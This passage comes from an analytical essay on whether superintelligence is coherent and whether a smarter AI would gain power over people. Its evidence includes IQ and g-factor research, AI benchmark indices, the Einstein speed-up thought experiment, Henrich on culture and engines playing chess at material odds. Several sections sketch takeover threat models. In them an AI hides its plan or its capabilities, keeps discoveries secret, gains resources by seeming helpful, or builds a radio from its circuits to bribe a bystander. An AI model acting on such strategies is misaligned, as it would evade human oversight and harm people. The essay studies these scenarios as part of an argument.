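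Pinker complained that no logician had ever outlined a normative model of general intelligence, and Legg and Hutter's formula is a serious attempt at one. But nobody can calculate it exactly, because it weights each environment by K, the length of the shortest program that describes it, and no program can work out K in every case. The weights also depend on the programming language used, and a different choice can change which of two agents scores higher. The formula gives a single number because Legg and Hutter chose a way to add up many different abilities.

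### General factors in people and animals

Sarah Constantin, another writer on AI, used Pinker's defence of g against him. As Aaronson relays her argument, g accounts for much of the variation in people's scores on nearly every intelligence test and correlates with physical features of the brain such as the thickness of the cortex. So g may well measure something that is still meaningful above the highest level yet seen in a human, though not all the way to "godlike infinity". Legg's thesis discusses this question at length.

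Pinker answered that g measures differences within the narrow human range. Human brains all have nearly the same design, so something that makes one work a little better, such as faster nerves or more tissue, may improve all its abilities. Among minds with different designs, abilities may not vary together.

Alexander replied to this in October 2026 by pointing to other species. Psychologists have given rats batteries of tests and found a factor like g. Reader, Hager and Laland found one in primates, and Alexander cites work by MacLean and colleagues as evidence of something similar in birds. He concludes that chimpanzees really are smarter than mice, and that the explanation may be as simple as how many neurons an animal has.

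Some of these studies are weaker evidence for this than others. Reader and colleagues counted how often scientists had reported behaviours such as innovation, tool use and social learning in different species, rather than testing the animals directly. MacLean and colleagues tested 36 species, but on only two tasks, both designed to measure self-control, which is too few to establish a factor that covers all of cognition.

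In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any general ability. If the mind contains hundreds of small, independent abilities and each test draws on many of them, any two tests will share some abilities. Their scores will therefore correlate, and a statistician will find a general factor. *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point with an imagined "Football Quotient" that combines the skills important to the game. Good players would score high on it, but no one would conclude that it measured a single underlying quantity.

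Thomson's result supports Pinker more on what g is than on what it can predict. If a hundred small abilities all improve, performance improves on every test that uses them, just as it would if a single general ability had improved. Pinker's comparison with horsepower has the same weakness. As he says, horsepower doesn't explain how cars move, but a car with much more of it will usually win a drag race.

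In his rejoinder of November 2026, Pinker again called intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir, according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical summary in the novelist's voice. The summary also reports his argument that humanity is protected because machines need chips and electricity that people supply. Robbins awards him the point on intelligence with the question "Smarter at what?" It is a good question, but it may have a definite answer, as the same question about a car may. The argument about chips is separate. It would still stand if intelligence were one quantity, and it could fail if people handed control of the power stations and chip factories to machines.

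### What the scores of AI models show

Alexander also cites evidence from AI. He writes that from GPT-2 to GPT-6, the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in these skills. Pinker wrote in 2022 that asking for the IQ of GPT-3 "makes no sense", but researchers have since looked for general factors in language models, as Spearman did in children.

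David Ilić, in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), analysed the scores of 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another. One factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variation and correlated moderately (0.49) with model size. Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and a basic facility with language) fitted their data from 29 models and 27 tasks better than one. Both studies predate today's systems, and many models on public leaderboards were closely related, which makes a single factor look stronger.

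Test scores could also rise together across generations of AI models without reflecting one underlying ability. More computing power and training data could raise them all, and so could developers who work on every weakness that a benchmark reveals. Similarly, rich countries have better roads and better dentists than poor ones because money pays for both, although roads and teeth have no mechanism in common. This weakens the case for a single ability, but it should not much reassure someone who fears what later models will do, since developers are still spending money on these improvements.

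The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets one number for ability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which reflects how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

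A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half marks, and one far above it should get nearly full marks. Epoch chooses the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores at once, so it can compare two models even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on this index in November 2026. On another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra was three points behind. Each index combines its own selection of tests, so whether one model is ahead of another can depend on the index.

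Epoch's index cannot show that intelligence is one quantity, because its method gives each model one number whatever the scores look like. The scale also has no natural zero, so a doubled score doesn't mean twice as much intelligence. Brock makes this criticism of the whole field, drawing on a 1997 paper by the psychologist Joel Michell. Amounts of a true quantity can be added together, as two short lengths make a longer one, and Michell argued that psychologists had never shown this for the attributes they measure. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which scratches which. The steps on that scale are unequal, since corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

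This is a good objection to the claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". It also applies to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who treated progress from a preschooler's level to a high-schooler's as a straight line that could be extended. But a ranking of minerals by hardness is enough to establish that diamond scratches every mineral below it.

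Two models with the same rank can differ considerably. According to *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz judged that GPT-6.2 Astra "has the intelligence" but had become less useful in many ways, and he kept using mainly a lower-ranked Claude model.

Uneven abilities matter for long plans because one weak skill can make the whole plan fail. If a plan has twenty steps and each has a 97 per cent chance of success, the chance that all twenty succeed is only about 54 per cent, unless the system can notice and repair its mistakes. When human opponents are looking for a system's weaknesses, its worst skills can matter as much as its best.

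### What the power claim needs

None of this evidence shows that intelligence is a single quantity, but the power claim does not need it to be one. The definition of superintelligence already covers a long list of tasks, and a system that beats another at every task on the list comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted. Kelly's many dimensions make it hard to say whether a squirrel is smarter than a calculator, but that difficulty does not arise when one system is better at everything.

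A takeover might need even less than that, because only some skills bring power. Squirrels are better than people at finding acorns, but this has not reduced people's influence over the world. A system far better than any human at planning, persuading, breaking into computers, designing technology and running large organisations could be dangerous even if it were bad at other things, such as writing poetry. It would not matter whether these skills came from one mechanism or many.

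*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) attributes the greatest human achievements to language, invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness. On this account, today's chatbots lack a body and apparently lack awareness. A critic who accepts the list can ask a more specific question, namely which of these ingredients a takeover would require. A body, or people willing to act as one, seems necessary at some point. It is less clear why a system would have to be deeply self-aware to break into a computer.

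But proponents who give up the idea that intelligence is one quantity lose an important reason to expect that success at one task will carry over to others. If a system proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would be strong evidence that it could soon talk a general into disobeying orders if both tasks needed more of the same ability, but much weaker evidence if intelligence is many abilities that happen to rise together. Scores on different benchmarks do correlate, but most benchmarks consist of tasks with answers that someone can check, such as proofs, programs and exam questions, and a system can practise these millions of times. It cannot practise on real generals at that scale, and nobody has measured how well a model's score in mathematics predicts its success against people who distrust it.

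A takeover scenario therefore needs a separate reason for each skill it depends on. A scenario that moves from brilliance at mathematics to irresistible persuasion without giving a reason fails the third condition of the test for magic. Peter Gerdes, commenting on the second exchange between Pinker and Aaronson, took Pinker to be expressing a similar doubt, that it is hard to think of a good argument that an AI with great powers of deduction would be more than "a really really smart guy", and that such a person is unlikely to take over the world. One can share this doubt and still agree with Aaronson that superintelligence is coherent and physically possible.

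## Whether superintelligence would differ in degree or in kind

Proponents of the takeover argument can agree that one very smart person is unlikely to take over the world, because many of them expect a superintelligence to differ from such a person in kind. But a difference in kind can mean at least three things:

- a superintelligence would have thoughts that no human could follow, however long they tried;
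- it would think much as humans do, but so much faster and in so many copies that the total amounted to something new;
- it would have as much power over humans as humans have over chimpanzees.

The takeover argument depends only on a gap in power, and people can rule others without having thoughts that their subjects cannot understand. In 1900 about a thousand members of the Indian Civil Service, with the support of an army and many Indian employees, administered a country of nearly 300 million people. The rulers and their subjects had the same kind of brain. Thoughts that humans cannot understand would also not be enough to give a machine power. Even if it proved theorems that nobody would ever understand, it would have no power over people if it could not act and nobody acted for it.

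A sceptic who rejects the idea that a superintelligence would have thoughts humans cannot understand still has to ask whether enough human-type thinking could produce the gap in power between it and humans.

### Einstein at a thousand times speed

In his first exchange with Pinker, Aaronson imagines an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. After a year it would have done a thousand years of thinking at Einstein's peak. In principle it could work by simulating his brain neuron by neuron, if thinking is a form of computation. It could ask living physicists to run experiments. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to build AI this way, but he chose a copy of a real person to avoid assuming anything that might be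 impossible.

He then adds sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all working with thousands of sped-up copies. He writes that these minds would run intellectual rings around humans, "not exactly as we do around chimpanzees, but not ...".

Pinker answered that in many areas Einstein was no genius. In the early 1950s Einstein declared that only a world government could stop humanity from destroying itself. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with atomic bombs unless it submitted to such a government. Speeding up either man's thinking would only have produced the same advice sooner. Mateus Araújo, commenting under the debate, thought Pinker was changing the standard for superintelligence, since Araújo would be satisfied with a machine that discovered relativity in a couple of hours. That seems right about physics,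 but a takeover would require good judgement about people and institutions. Faster thinking gives someone with poor judgement more time to reconsider but doesn't improve their instincts.

Pinker's other main objection is that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a constant factor faster achieves very little. Suppose that a theory consists of n yes-or-no choices. There are then 2ⁿ possible theories, and a thousandfold increase in speed makes up for only about ten extra choices, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A searcher who could previously try every theory with 50 choices could now try every theory with 60 in the same time, which hardly helps if the true theory has 200. Pinker concludes that progress depends on looking in the tiny region where the truth is likely to be, which takes better thinking and not just faster thinking.

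Aaronson called Pinker's argument a "switcheroo". The AI in the thought experiment starts with Einstein's talent for looking in the right region of possible theories, and is then made faster. Pinker's arithmetic applies to someone who tries theories blindly. If Einstein needed ten years to find a theory, a thousandfold speed-up would cut that to less than four days, and the number of wrong theories he never considered would not affect the result.

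This answers the objection for any problem Einstein would have solved eventually, but it leaves open how many such problems there were. The computer scientist Ernest Davis imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. The likely result would be thousands of mediocre papers. Davis accepted that a faster Einstein might have produced his great papers of 1905 in a day and general relativity in a week, but thought nobody could be confident how much more would have followed.

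4gravitons' *Einstein-Years* (2022), a physicist's blog post, points out that Einstein spent decades of his 76 years on a unified theory and, as far as the physicist knows, made no useful progress. The post argues that Einstein's background and temperament suited certain problems, and that he ran out of those problems rather than declining with age. It suggests that he would probably have run out even with a thousand years. Aaronson considers this possible but radical, and certainly not a position to assume by default.

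But the physicist agrees with Aaronson on the larger point. Over a century, many physicists together found the Standard Model, the modern theory of elementary particles, which Einstein would not have found alone in the same time. An AI that simulated a population of scientists, with new geniuses appearing over time, could keep making discoveries. A million copies of one mind would be less useful, because they would tend to share its blind spots.

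Adding more researchers brings diminishing returns, even if they are varied. In one of the growth models that Ord discusses, the rate of discovery is proportional to L^λ, where L is the amount of research labour and λ is at most 1. When λ is less than 1, researchers working at the same time get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. A million AI researchers working at a thousand times human speed would do more than a hundred times as much work as the world's roughly nine million human researchers. If λ were ½, discovery would speed up about tenfold, so a decade would bring about a century's worth of ideas. The model also allows for ideas becoming harder to find, which would reduce the gain. On the other hand, Ord points out that a growing supply of AI labour is not yet an intelligence explosion, and that AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

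An army from 1914 would have had no chance against one from 2014. So more thinking of the human kind could be enough to produce a large gap in power, provided that someone turns the ideas into working technology and the other side doesn't get hold of the same ideas.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be understood. He draws a parallel with computers. Early calculating machines could do only the sums that their makers had built in, but a machine with a small set of basic operations and enough memory can run any program that any other computer can run. A faster computer runs the same programs sooner, and one with more memory can run longer programs.

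Deutsch thinks that humans made a similar jump when they became able to invent and criticise explanations. An AI that could do this would be a universal explainer too, so it could surpass humans only in speed and memory. People can add to their own with computers, or even with pencil and paper. Evidence for this view is that people have explained quasars and quantum mechanics, although none of their ancestors needed to understand either.

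One objection is that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. A six-year-old can learn the few logical operations that make up every program. With enough paper and patience, the child could check a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem line by line and learn nothing about number theory. Deutsch can reply that he never equated computation with understanding, since ordinary computers run any program but explain nothing. But then the mathematics of computation doesn't prove that human understanding is unlimited, and the claim needs other evidence. Such evidence is hard to find, because nobody could give an example of a thought that humans cannot think even if such thoughts existed.

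Even if Deutsch is right, differences in speed and memory can be enormous. At the ten-thousandfold speed that MIRI imagines, an AI could put more thinking into a plan in one month than a person could in a lifetime. Someone trying to stop the plan would gain little from being able to understand it eventually. But following an explanation usually takes much less time than finding it.

### A superhuman find that people could follow

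The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³. For decades nobody could lower either exponent, and computer scientists came to assume that nobody ever would. They used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft from about two years earlier that describes both assumptions as widely believed and endorses them.

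In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both with an algorithm that Claude had discovered. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem. It wrote 16 million tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) with no human input.

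The algorithm multiplies two long, thin matrices (tables of numbers) but computes only selected entries of the product. It uses a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, leaving out the operations that contribute only to the other entries. Computer scientists had already shown how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into problems of this type, so both became faster to solve. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for shortest paths. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1 per cent smaller than n², so the result matters for theory but not yet for practice.

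Anthropic showed the algorithm to the two authors in September. Within weeks they had understood, simplified and strengthened it, for example by making it work when the requests for entries arrive one at a time. They had previously tried similar approaches that started from other formulas, and had failed. Vassilevska Williams later gave two public Claude models a student's notes on the earlier attempts, along with Coppersmith's paper. Both models refuted a related set of conjectures in under half an hour, then found a fast enough algorithm within about 45 more minutes. Without the notes, neither could refute the conjectures in three tries. So people had been very close to the result, and their ideas made a large difference to what the public models could do.

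Others soon built on the discovery. On 17 November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) published a different algorithm for 3SUM in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*. They also refuted, for every odd k, a more general assumption about finding k numbers with a given sum. Fischer (2026) calls the original result a "spectacular breakthrough" in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* and says that researchers now have to work out which of the problems they had thought hard really are hard.

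Claude's discovery was superhuman in that experts had tried and failed to make it. But it extended a human line of thought, and people could follow it. Deutsch would expect this, though one proof that people can follow doesn't show that they could follow every proof.

People have not kept up with every result so quickly. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), posted on 27 October, refutes another central assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, by giving a faster way to decide whether a long list of simple logical conditions can all be true together. A proof-checking program has confirmed the result, but the paper's page carries the label "Human understanding: some parts", so people can know a result is true before they know why. The label describes how much people understood at the time, and they may still learn the rest. If AIs produce such results faster than people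 can study them, the backlog of results that people don't fully understand will grow.

Mathematics is also a favourable case for human understanding, because the people who had the proof wanted others to follow it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could study Claude's algorithm because Anthropic gave it to them. An AI planning a takeover would have strong reason to hide its plan.

### Chimpanzees and accumulated culture

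Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and humans decide what happens to chimpanzees. Proponents often argue that a similar gap in intelligence between AIs and humans would bring a similar gap in power. But *Homo sapiens* has existed for some 300,000 years, and for most of that time people lived by hunting and gathering in small groups. They were formidable hunters, but they had far less power than people have now. Most of the growth in human power came in the last few thousand years. The brain did not grow comparably in that time, but culture did, meaning the stock of tools, skills and institutions that each generation learns from the last and adds to.

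The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes this case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which crossed Australia in 1860–61. On the way back, its leaders ran out of food at Cooper Creek, where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years. They ate a local fern called nardoo but didn't know how to prepare it safely, and both died. A companion, John King, survived because the local Yandruwandha people took him in. The explorers were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they could not work out in a few weeks what others had learned over many generations.

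Tests on young children support the same conclusion. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared 105 two-year-olds with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning from others. The ability to absorb a culture must still depend partly on the brain, because chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn to talk. But if that ability was the decisive step, humans have already taken it, and a superintelligence would not necessarily gain another advantage of the same kind over them.

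In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, the podcaster Patel discussed Henrich's argument with Alexander, who thinks the comparison with the explorers is unfair because Aboriginal people had a 50,000-year head start. Patel answered that people ask something similar of superintelligence when they expect it to advance civilisation by centuries in a few years. Alexander replied that a team of ethnobotanists with modern methods could work out which Australian plants are safe to eat in less than 50,000 years, and Patel agreed. The example suggests that skilled investigators can acquire knowledge faster than the people who first discovered it. It also supports Henrich, since the ethnobotanists would have learned most of their skill from earlier scientists.

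If culture explains human dominance, a larger brain is no guarantee of power. But AIs may be better than humans at accumulating culture. A simple model that Henrich published in 2004 helps to explain why. In each generation, N learners try to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, but the results vary, with a spread of β, and occasionally a learner surpasses the teacher. The group's average skill then changes by

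Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

A group needs about 80 learners to avoid losing the skill if α is five times β, and about 12,000 if α is ten times β. Henrich used the model to explain why the people of Tasmania seem to have lost some of their technology after rising seas cut them off from the mainland, though other researchers dispute this explanation.

An AI can copy everything it has learned without error, which makes α zero. A skill would then survive even in a very small group. A surgeon needs more than a decade of training, whereas a new copy of a trained AI immediately has all the skills of the original. AIs also start with a large share of human culture, because developers train them on much of what people have written. But they lack the know-how that nobody wrote down, such as the tricks experienced workers use to keep a factory running. Perfect copying adds nothing new by itself, so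 the copies would still have to try different things and share what worked.

Unlike chimpanzees, which have never been able to join in human culture, humans can join in whatever culture AIs develop. Chan and colleagues, for example, took only weeks to build on a discovery of Claude's. As long as people can learn what AIs learn, AI discoveries add to human power as well. The gap in power between AIs and people would widen if AIs kept important discoveries secret, or made them faster than people could understand and use them.

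## Predicting that a stronger mind wins without saying how

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), an essay in MIT Technology Review, the roboticist Rodney Brooks imagines bringing Isaac Newton to the present day and handing him an iPhone in the chapel of his old Cambridge college. The phone plays church music, displays Newton's own annotated copy of his *Principia* and does sums very fast. Newton had no scientific understanding of electricity, so he would have no idea how the phone worked or, therefore, what it couldn't do. He had split sunlight with a prism, and he might expect the phone to shine for ever, as a prism does, and never guess that it needs recharging. He also never separated chemistry from alchemy, so he might wonder whether a device that makes light without fire can turn lead into gold.

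Brooks thinks people who argue about artificial general intelligence are in Newton's position. He uses the term for machines that act on their own in the world, much as living beings do. Nobody has built one, so nobody knows its limits. When Brooks doubts that it would be dangerous, people tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, and he replies that this is not an argument. "Nothing in the universe is without limit", he writes, and a claim about a technology with no known limits "can never be refuted".

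Newton would have been just as wrong, though, to assume that the phone could not carry his voice to China. Someone who doesn't know a technology's limits has no more reason to assume that they are low than that they are high. Newton could also have tested the phone and learned by the next morning that its battery runs down. Claims about superintelligence are harder to refute because nobody has one to test.

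### Knowing the destination but not the route

Eliezer Yudkowsky answers this kind of objection by arguing that people can often know how something will end without knowing how it will get there. His essay *Belief in Intelligence* describes a visitor to a strange city who gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor can't predict each turn the friend will take, but can confidently predict that the car will reach the airport. To do so, the visitor has to know that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city.

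Yudkowsky also gives a chess example, in which he could not predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, any better than those of a lesser grandmaster, because for either player he would guess the best move he could see himself. But he could predict that Kasparov would win, and the game could prove him wrong. So a prediction can still be tested when it doesn't say how the outcome will come about.

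The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, applies this to AI. Its page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* uses the chess engine Stockfish as an example. Anyone who could predict Stockfish's moves could play as well as Stockfish, but predicting that it will beat a human takes no skill. The rules of chess determine which positions lead to a win, but no player can follow all their consequences, so a surprising move from a stronger player suggests that the observer has missed a consequence. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict its actions and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals.

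Chess players can put a number on such predictions. In the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If d is 400, the stronger player should take about 91 per cent of the points. The formula contains nothing about openings or tactics. But it needs two ratings, and ratings come from the results of earlier games. Nobody has a rating for taking over the world.

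The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* draws a similar contrast between early mortality statistics and "P(doom)", slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before age six. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. A P(doom) isn't based on any such records, whether it is 10 per cent or 90.

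### Air conditioners and lead into gold

Yudkowsky accepts the word "magic", but in *Recursion, Magic* (Yudkowsky, 2008) he uses it to mean a feat that people of an earlier time would have thought impossible or not thought of at all. Victorians asked about the future would have talked about flying machines and gigantic engines, and a few might have suggested space travel, but hardly any would have thought of nanotechnology. A gun is magic to a wolf in the same sense. He concludes that anyone who builds a mind smarter than their own should expect it to surprise them.

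*Strong uncontainability*, an encyclopedia entry that develops this idea, asks how someone in the tenth century would have cooled a house. They might have diverted a stream through the living room. They would not have thought of an air conditioner, and even an exact blueprint would not have helped, because they didn't know that a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands. An air conditioner relies on this to carry heat out of a cool room into a hot street. Its compressor uses energy to move the heat, so it breaks no law of nature, but it would seem to break one to someone who knew only that heat flows from hot things to cold ones.

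The example gives proponents a good excuse for not describing the method, but no reason to think that a method exists. If the tenth-century householder had seen blueprints for an air conditioner and a perpetual motion machine, both would have seemed equally mysterious, though only the air conditioner would have worked. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made much the same complaint, writing that people are bad at predicting which impossible-looking feats will be achieved and that cranks of all kinds appeal to the same history.

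Another reader thought that forecasters in 1900 would have got some limits right, and quoted the physicist Arthur Eddington, who saw no hope for any theory that contradicts the second law of thermodynamics. *Strong uncontainability* also allows for such limits. Its example is that no mind, however clever, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons but don't change the nucleus, which is what makes an atom lead. Physicists have, however, made tiny amounts of gold from lead by removing three protons from the nucleus. A critic of the alchemists could therefore have been right that chemistry would never do it but wrong that nobody ever would. Known laws can rule out a particular method with great confidence, but to rule out a result, a critic has to rule out every method, including those nobody has thought of yet.

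### Closed games and open domains

In some contests there are no unknown methods. Players can fill the nine squares of noughts and crosses in at most 362,880 orders, and a child can learn to play perfectly. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect player can only draw against such a child, so a superintelligence would do no better. Chess, by contrast, has roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions, enough for a stronger player to find moves that a weaker one doesn't foresee.

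Chess is still closed in another way, because everyone knows all the rules. However good an engine is, its bishop can't leave squares of one colour. *Rich domain*, a related entry, calls a domain rich if people cannot search it for all the best strategies and cannot easily rule out an outcome from what they know about how the domain works. The entry's scale of examples runs from noughts and crosses as a pure game, through chess and Go, to the human brain, the internet and the real world. Noughts and crosses played in the real world comes after Go, since a machine might have options that are not in the rules. In Arbital's example, the machine turns some of its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

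A domain with more options gives a stronger mind more ways to win, but it also makes the result harder to predict. Where some options are unknown, some obstacles are too, and nobody can say how much a given lead in skill would help. We can infer that the smarter side will win only if it has a record of winning in that domain, or in one that works similarly, and can make moves its opponent cannot foresee. It also must not start with a handicap that no skill could overcome, as the chess engine Stockfish would if it had only a king.

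It is clear that a takeover would offer moves that people don't foresee and that there is no track record to judge from. The handicap is harder to judge. An AI without a body, property or legal rights would face billions of people who have all three. In chess, people can at least test how far skill makes up for missing pieces.

### Chess without a rook

Beginners learn that a knight is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Among strong human players, an extra rook at the start is normally enough to win. Several programmers outside the main Leela Chess Zero team have adapted the open-source chess engine to start games without some of its pieces.

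Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event in which strong players competed for prize money at a slow, "classical" time limit, while the engine moved at the speed of a fast game and played up to a dozen opponents at once. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the engines on his home computers, has reported other matches in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, about Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), about a prize for beating an engine that gives up its queen in return for a knight. The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* covers a slow match in January 2025.

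| The engine gives up | Time per player | Opponents | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | 22–9 |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average 2714 | 44½–14½ |
| A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura | 9½–4½ |
| A knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura | 14–2 |
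| A knight | Classical | Joel Benjamin | Close defeat |
| A queen | Bullet (very fast) | Hikaru Nakamura | Drawn match |
| A queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong | 14–20 |

Experts underestimated these engines. Nakamura had expected the missing rook to matter more than it did. In the queen-for-knight challenge, grandmasters, international masters and one other strong player played more than 400 games at the time limit in the table. Only Xiong, whose international rating for fast chess is above 2700, had a winning score. The games that the engine lost averaged more than 70 moves. It often aimed for blocked positions, in which even a huge material advantage is hard to use.

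More time helped people a great deal. For a 60-move game, players had two hours each in Jerusalem and five minutes in the fast games. The Leela Chess Zero project calculates that the engine without a rook performed like a player rated 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in Jerusalem. The comparison is rough because the opponents were different, but under the Elo formula a player with a lead of that size would be expected to score about 97 per cent of the points. Even in Jerusalem, people had to play almost perfectly to win. Nobody with an extra rook won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by the chess site Lichess, and some lost with over 90. The five who won simplified the game into endings they knew how to win. The project estimates that at the Jerusalem speed a typical international master, rated about 2400, would break even with an extra rook, and a strong grandmaster with an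 extra knight.

These scores show that a large advantage in material does not make the weaker mind safe, which should make people less sure that humanity's head start would protect it. But the engine's scores also fall with each increase in the handicap and in the time that people have to think, and there is no way to work out how many rooks would be equivalent to armies, power stations and several billion people. A chess player also knows from the first move that the engine is trying to win, whereas people might not realise that a superintelligence was seeking control and might give it more resources because it had been helpful.

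### The world is not chess

A critic in Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology, objects that chess, unlike the world, is bounded, symmetrical and easy to simulate, so an AI can improve by playing itself millions of times. A reader replied that these differences explain why superhuman chess engines arrived decades before anything more general, and that AI already copes with many tasks much messier than chess. The handicap games also suggest that symmetry matters less than the critic thought. The point about simulation still holds, because Leela's handicap versions had played more than a million games against people by December 2025, while no AI could rehearse a takeover even once without risking detection.

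Chess also keeps a larger side from using its numbers as it could in the world, because each side gets only one move per turn. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the EA Forum, imagines all the world's grandmasters working together against DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, with a day for each move. Its author would bet a life's savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before the humans won one. That may well be right, but a thousand people opposing an AI in the world could do a thousand different things at once.

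Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects instead to Yudkowsky and Soares defining intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. If intelligence includes steering, then an intelligent enough system controls the world by definition, and the argument is circular. Google Maps can predict how long a commute will take, but it can't clear the traffic. The same gap between predicting and steering exists in Yudkowsky's own example, where the visitor can count on reaching the airport partly because the friend has a car.

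Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work and that critics say will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of reasoning more like theologians than scientists. They ask for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, and call one that predicts only the behaviour of future superintelligences "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't ask for evidence from an actual hostile superintelligence, which would be unreasonable. They mainly attack the claim that AIs will have alien goals. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, or how easy it would be to make them friendly, and then declared that such models had always been compatible with their theory.

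The demand for earlier predictions is reasonable. A doctor who says that a disease will kill a patient can usually name some symptoms that will come first. But untestability applies to both sides of this dispute. Suppose one person expects very capable AIs that eventually take over, and another expects equally capable AIs that never do. There may be no evidence that distinguishes the two forecasts until an AI takes over or tries to, and in that case the reassuring forecast is no more scientific than the frightening one. Yudkowsky and Soares also explain the lack of a decisive test by arguing that the first AI able to win would leave nobody able to learn from the result. That would explain why a true warning might be hard to check, but it would not justify putting the probability of extinction above 90 per cent.

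Barnett and colleagues also suggest how the power claim could become testable. They doubt that a sharp line will separate AIs too weak to resist control from AIs strong enough to take over. They point out that Microsoft is somewhere in between, since nobody could simply switch it off but it couldn't conquer the world. If AIs pass through the same middle range, people will see how much power each increase in intelligence brings. Brooks made a similar prediction in 2017, that merely annoying machines would come long before evil ones. This gradual path is also a forecast, and it would fail if AIs in the middle range hid what they could do or moved through it within weeks.

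### Forecasts that people could check

Forecasts about what AI would be able to do have been much easier to score, and many critics have done badly. In 2017 Brooks called the success of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, "an isolated event". In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome their failures at simple arithmetic, but by GPT-4 they had. According to Alexander, Pinker noted in 2023 that the AIs of the day could not work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Exponential improvement means doubling at regular intervals, and the length of the software tasks that AI can handle had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The doublings have since come faster.

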